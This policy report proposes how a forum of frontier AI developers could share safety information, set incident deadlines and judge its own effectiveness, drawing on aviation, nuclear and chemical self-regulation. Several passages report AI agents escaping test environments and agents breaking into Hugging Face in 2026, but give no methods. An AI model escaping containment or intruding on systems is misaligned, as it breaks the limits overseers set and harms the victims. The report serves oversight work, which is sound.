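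Even a perfect notification rule would not have shortened the delay between June and August, because the deadline starts only when the company knows about the intrusion. That delay was probably the longer of the two. In the next round of reports, each developer should therefore state the longest time that an agent's outside connections can go unreviewed and, for every incident in the past year, how many days it took to discover the incident and then to tell the victim. A developer that takes 60 days to discover an intrusion and one day to report it needs better monitoring, whereas if it discovers the intrusion within a day but takes 30 days to report it, its lawyers are probably causing the delay.

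### A twelve-month calendar

The calendar below would suit a forum of frontier developers, auditors and a regulator or safety institute. It starts in January 2027, so the first meeting can use the accord's deadlines.

| When | What happens | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| January | Publish the template, with ten core questions and one section on a new subject, such as isolating agents | Host |
| February | Meet to check the accord's December and January promises; try the template on one past incident and correct unclear questions | Members and auditors |
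| March | Submit reports on practices, with existing and planned measures in separate columns | Developers |
| April | Mark each important answer as supported, contradicted or impossible to check | Auditors |
| May | Publish the non-sensitive answers side by side, without a ranking | Host |
| June | Meet to discuss the gaps; each developer promises up to three improvements, with dates | Members and auditors |
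| July | Update reports on the most capable models | Developers |
| August | Run an unannounced exercise with an invented incident and time how long each developer takes to reach the right authority | Host |
| September | Report progress on the June promises, with evidence | Developers |
| October | Propose new questions and invite public comments for four weeks | Host |
| November | Meet to settle the next template and record objections | Members and auditors |
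| December | Publish the new template with reasons for each change, and the status of every promise | Host |
| Before any release | Deliver the model report to the regulator or safety institute | The developer |
| After any serious incident | Notify the victim and its government within 24 hours, send a fuller report within 72 hours, update it every four weeks, and finish it within 60 days of resolution | The developer |

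The model reports, the Hiroshima form and any Paris directory will overlap, so the host should let developers reuse text and ask only for what is missing. Reused text must appear in full, with its date, because a link may lead to a different policy a year later. A small host could skip the August exercise in the first year but should keep the June and November meetings, because without them developers would keep filing reports that answer the same weak questions.

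## Judging whether the forum works

A host can hold every scheduled meeting without reducing anyone's exposure to the next escaped model. Funders and members therefore need evidence that the meetings change something, and the figures that are easiest to collect are the weakest evidence of that.

### What to count

The easiest things to measure are how many meetings took place, which organisations came, and whether they kept sending people who could make commitments on their behalf. Falling attendance is a useful warning, but high attendance is weak evidence that the forum works, because a company may come to protect its reputation or to hear what its rivals and regulators are planning.

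Disclosure of information that wasn't already public is a better sign. The recipients should do the counting, since a company tends to think its own disclosures are valuable. After each meeting, participants could tell the host privately which items were new to them and whether they acted on them. A simple count would give reports of twenty minor jailbreaks more weight than one admission that a model escaped. The count can also fall for a good reason, if members start to publish what they used to share in private.

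Changes in members' practice are stronger evidence because they cost money. For example, a developer might have cut its test agents off from the internet since a meeting on the subject. A reviewer should confirm this by inspecting the systems or asking an auditor, since a company can rewrite its policy without changing anything else. The developer may also have planned the change long before the meeting. To account for this, members could give the host a sealed list of planned changes beforehand, and the host would not count those.

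To measure whether warnings arrive faster, the host can count the days between a company discovering an incident and the victim hearing about it. For the Australian portal, this took between 10 and 40 days. A company can shorten the delay by passing on every suspicion at once, but this may produce many false alarms. Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, cites an estimate that 81 to 87 per cent of collision alerts in American air traffic control are nuisance alerts, and warns that so many may dull controllers' response to critical ones.

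The number of incident reports is even harder to interpret, because a rise may mean more incidents or more honest reporting. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the January 2025 collision of an airliner and an army helicopter near Washington, which killed 67 people. According to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB*, the board heard that air traffic staff feared retaliation and that managers "often discouraged filing reports because it made the facility look bad". A forum that praises members for having few incidents to report gives them the same incentive not to report.

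Fewer or smaller harms would be the best evidence that the forum works, but serious incidents are too rare for a yearly count to be strong evidence. If developers cause an average of four independent incidents a year, there is a 24 per cent chance that a given year will have two or fewer even if the forum does nothing. If the forum halves the average, there is still a 14 per cent chance of four or more. The count also needs a denominator, such as the number of agents running. If developers run three times as many agents and cause twice as many incidents, the rate per agent has fallen by a third, although more people have been harmed.

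### Why cause is hard to establish

Companies choose whether to join, so members may differ from non-members before the first meeting. This difference makes the forum look effective if developers that already take safety seriously are more willing to attend, or useless or harmful if companies with bad records join to deflect criticism.

A forum's effect is hard to separate from the effects of other events. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August, and six companies signed the White House accord in September. If a developer tightened its test environment in October, the reason could be any of these events or a discussion in a forum.

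Comparing members with non-members helps a little. If members' average time to warn a victim falls from 30 days to 12, while non-members' falls from 30 to 18, members improved by 18 days and non-members by 12, so the forum's estimated effect is 6 days. This assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the forum. With three or four companies in each group, one slow case could produce the whole difference. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, also point out that in concentrated industries nearly all firms tend to join a programme at the same time, which leaves no non-members for comparison.

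A host can get better evidence by comparing subjects instead of companies. It could list ten minor weaknesses that several members share, draw five at random to discuss this year and leave the rest until next year. If members fix four of the discussed weaknesses within six months but only one of the others, a new law or a shocking incident is less likely to explain the difference, since it would probably have affected both groups. Ten weaknesses are too few for certainty, and the host can't use this method for any that are dangerous enough to need fixing now.

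### What researchers have measured in AI

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House on matters such as testing, security and sharing information. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored each company on evidence it had published itself by 31 December 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator, and agreed on about three quarters. The whole team settled the rest, and they blame much of the disagreement on vague wording in the commitments.

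| Company | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3 |
| Anthropic | 80.0 |
| Google | 76.7 |
| Microsoft | 73.3 |
| Amazon, Meta | 66.7 |
| IBM | 53.3 |
| Adobe, Nvidia, Salesforce | 50.0 |
| Cohere | 43.3 |
| Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 36.7 |
| Apple | 13.3 |

(One passage of the study gives Adobe 36.7 per cent, but its averages work only if Adobe scored 50.)

The results on sharing information depend heavily on what a reviewer counts. All sixteen companies got the point for joining a forum or similar mechanism, because all belonged to the NIST consortium, whose meeting records remain unpublished. Nine got a point for sharing information with other companies, and seven got one for belonging to a forum that shares information on risks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the American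 safety institute test their models.

A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company that shared secrets responsibly could still score badly. This may partly explain the results on protecting model weights, where eleven companies scored zero and the average was about 17 per cent. Wang and colleagues accept that publishing every security measure would help thieves, but some companies published useful information, so the others probably could too.

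The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, averaging 74.4 per cent against 40.7 for the other ten companies. The Forum has published guidance on safety frameworks, which may have helped. But Amazon and Meta had joined only in May 2024, seven months before the evidence ended. All six members were also among the first seven companies to sign the commitments, so their early start may explain some of the gap. The seventh, Inflection, wasn't a member and scored 36.7 per cent, but Microsoft had hired most of its staff in March 2024, which could account for the low score.

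The other study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), examines companies' promises instead of their conduct. It scored twelve companies' published safety frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most of the researchers worked at SaferAI, the non-profit that later signed the Paris Call. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent and Cohere lowest with 8, and the median was 18. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit. The low scores are less shocking because the criteria demand practices that other industries took decades to develop.

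Stelling and colleagues' most useful figure for a forum is 54 per cent, the score an imaginary company would get by copying the best practice of its peers on every criterion. A forum that spreads good practice should bring the median score closer to this ceiling. If the median rose from 18 to 30 per cent and the ceiling stayed at 54, the gap would shrink by a third. But a company could raise its score just by improving the text of its commitments, so somebody should also check what it does. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. A forum could ask members to explain every such change at the next meeting.

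Both sets of scores are out of date. Since the White House study's evidence cutoff, the Frontier Model Forum's members have signed their information-sharing agreement, several developers have reported to the OECD, and OpenAI has let in outside assessors. Companies would probably now score higher for sharing with each other. Their record with governments is more mixed, since Anthropic didn't submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to British testers in September 2026. Scores on internal audit should rise if the companies in the White House accord meet their deadline of 31 December.

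### Airlines and the 80 per cent target

Older industries have longer records. In the 30 months to January 1997, US airlines had 13 major fatal accidents, in which 841 people died. A White House commission responded by setting a target of reducing the fatal accident rate "by a factor of five within ten years", a cut of 80 per cent, according to an overview from the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST). Government and industry formed CAST in 1997, with one chair from each side.

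Robert Matthews, a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) analyst who took part, gave an account in AeroSafety World (2007). Members sent senior people who could commit their organisations to specific actions. Nobody could pass on sensitive data without the owner's permission. For each main type of accident, a team of analysts worked out the sequence of events and listed possible remedies. The team on crashes into terrain studied ten accidents and listed 106 remedies. Another team then rejected remedies that were too expensive, slow or impractical, and wrote a plan setting out who would do what, by when and at what cost.

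A permanent measurement team weighted past accidents by severity and estimated how much risk each project would remove. It also tracked whether members carried out the projects, and they had completed 40 of 65 by October 2007. The team estimated that the plan would cost $540 million over 13 years and that having fewer accidents would save more than $670 million a year. Those estimated savings gave airlines a clear reason to keep attending, but an AI forum would struggle to produce a similar calculation.

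CAST estimated that its projects had cut risk by 73 per cent by 2007, just short of the target. The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) claims that fatality risk fell by 83 per cent between 1998 and 2008, which would beat the target. The figures cover different periods, and CAST estimated only the effect of its own projects, while the FAA also credits new aircraft, regulations and other activities. Neither figure is simply the accident rate that the commission wanted to reduce. CAST's next goal was to cut fatality risk by at least 50 per cent from 2010 to 2025. A forum that sets a target should decide in advance what it will measure, and somebody outside the forum should calculate the result.

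The record is more convincing for single problems. By 2018 CAST was also using a shared database that covered 99 per cent of American commercial airline operations. Voluntary reports showed that an alarm meant to stop pilots from flying into the ground sometimes went off when pilots saw no danger, and that pilots were getting used to it. CAST developed two remedies, and reports of needless alarms fell. An outsider can trace that case from the shared information to the change in practice and the result.

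Airlines adopt CAST's remedies voluntarily, but FAA inspectors check whether each airline has considered the risks CAST identified. Airlines that haven't may face more inspections.

The collision near Washington shows that sharing data doesn't prevent accidents unless somebody acts on it. NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) concludes that the FAA had data showing repeated close encounters between helicopters and airplanes near the airport, but didn't analyse it sufficiently or act in time. The Washington Examiner reports more than 15,200 separation incidents since 2021. The FAA was CAST's main government partner, so a forum's review should cover the regulator as well as the companies.

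### Nuclear plants and inspection by peers

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. INPO inspects and grades each plant roughly every two years, using teams that include staff from other plants. It keeps the grades from the public but tells the heads of other utilities who is doing badly. The industry's mutual insurer requires membership and considers the grades when it sets premiums.

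The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. He judged INPO highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, summarise the conditions he thought had helped: few companies were involved, regulation limited competition between them, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and once the NRC ordered a shutdown.

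Peer pressure alone was sometimes too weak. INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC closed the plant because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then complained to the owner's board, and the company's most senior executives left.

INPO's success is hard to prove, despite its reputation. Every utility with a nuclear plant joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with, and the NRC also tightened its own rules after the accident that led to INPO's founding. Rees's book is good evidence of how the pressure worked, but not of how much safer INPO made the plants.

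### Chemical companies and a code without penalties

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Polls found unfavourable opinions of the American chemical industry rose from 40 to 58 per cent during the decade. In 1989 the industry's main association made a programme called Responsible Care compulsory for its members. Its codes contained more than 100 management practices, but they told companies to reduce pollution without specifying by how much. Companies assessed themselves each year and did not have to submit to outside checks. When King and Lenox studied the programme, the association had never expelled a member for failing to follow it.

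King and Lenox could compare members with non-members because factories had to report toxic emissions to the government. Their 2000 study covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with those expected for its size and type of production. On this measure, companies with worse records were more likely to be members, and members then improved more slowly than non-members.

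When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms, the effect of membership was no longer statistically significant. The safest conclusion is that there is no sign the programme sped up members' improvement, not that it did harm. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so anyone who looked only at that total could have judged Responsible Care a success.

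Gamper-Rabindran and Finger dealt with self-selection more directly, using data on 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001. They looked for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were studying. For example, local pressure to clean up a Dow factory in New Jersey may make membership more attractive to Dow, but it doesn't directly reduce pollution at Dow's factory in Louisiana. They found no reduction in members' pollution intensity compared with similar non-members. In some of their estimates, members' toxicity-weighted air pollution intensity rose by 7 to 9 per cent relative to non-members. These results apply to the programme before 2002, when it had no compulsory outside certification.

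### What separated success from failure

The table compares the three cases with frontier AI. Three cases are too few to tell which condition mattered most, especially since the successful ones had several advantages at once.

| Condition | CAST | INPO | Responsible Care before 2002 | Frontier AI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed measure of harm | Accident risk, weighted by severity | Common inspection grades, a measure of performance | Companies set their own targets | None; definitions of an incident differ |
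| Informed outsider | FAA inspectors and public accident investigations | Inspectors from other plants, with the NRC behind them | None required | A few assessors with limited access |
| Regulator in reserve | FAA | NRC | None enforced the code | AI Office in the EU; no equivalent federal regulator in the US |
| Cost of failing | More inspections | Higher premiums, pressure from peers, possible shutdown | Expulsion, never used | Fines in the EU and California; no known penalty under the White House accord |
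| Shared fate | Strong | Very strong | Mostly reputation | Partial |

The chemical companies also had a shared fate, and it clearly wasn't enough. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, notes that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails. Each company is then tempted to leave the effort to the others. King and Lenox add that a trade association can protect a shared reputation by improving the industry's image without reducing its pollution. AI developers could likewise use a well-publicised forum to improve their image without changing their conduct.

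Developers' fates are also less closely tied than those of nuclear utilities. The 2026 escapes brought scrutiny to all the large laboratories, but a customer who loses faith in OpenAI can move to Anthropic the same day, whereas a household in 1980 couldn't switch to another utility's reactor. Airlines compete and still share safety data, so cooperation among competitors is possible, but competition makes it more important that a company can't gain by hiding a problem.

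King and Lenox suggest that effective self-regulation may need explicit sanctions, administered by "informed outsiders". The closest equivalent for AI is in Europe, where the AI Office can demand evidence and fine providers. In California, as Stelling and colleagues note, a large developer faces fines of up to $1 million for each violation of its own safety framework, though the law doesn't make clear what counts as a violation. These fines give developers some reason to keep their promises, but also a reason to word them vaguely.

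The lack of a harm measure may be the easiest gap to close. Aviation had decades of accident records when CAST began, while AI developers don't yet count the same events. A forum could start by counting escapes from test environments per million hours of agent testing, and have an auditor check both the escapes and the hours. Developers would test in different ways, so early comparisons between them would mean little, but each company could compare its own figures from year to year.

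### A one-page review

An outsider can complete the review below from public documents in a day or two. "Shown" means anyone can check the answer, "claimed" means only the forum or its members vouch for it, and "unknown" means the public evidence doesn't settle it. The reviewer should send the draft to the host, allow two weeks for corrections and publish the host's reply with the review. The example covers the Frontier Model Forum as of 4 December 2026.

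| Question | Grade | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Do the same members keep taking part? | Shown, in part | The founders have stayed since 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024; attendance at meetings isn't public |
| Do members disclose anything new to each other? | Claimed | The Forum lists the kinds of material but gives no numbers |
| Have members changed their practice as a result? | Claimed | The Forum reports concrete improvements, which no outsider has confirmed |
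| Do warnings arrive sooner? | Unknown | The Forum publishes no times, and outsiders don't know whether any member warned the others before the July break-in |
| Have harms fallen? | Unknown | Four members confirmed escapes in 2026, but no comparable count exists for earlier years |
| Would members have done the same anyway? | Unknown | Members scored well in 2024, but they were large companies and early signatories |
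| Can an informed outsider check? | No | Governments and auditors don't receive what members share with each other |
| Does a member lose anything by failing? | No | The Forum has no known power to fine a member, and no expulsion is known |

The last two answers are "no", which is a reason to treat every "claimed" above them as unproven. The Frontier Model Forum is evidently active, but its design resembles Responsible Care more than INPO. It could improve several of these answers without revealing secrets by publishing audited figures each year on how many warnings members exchanged, how long a typical warning took, and how many safeguards members changed because of a warning.
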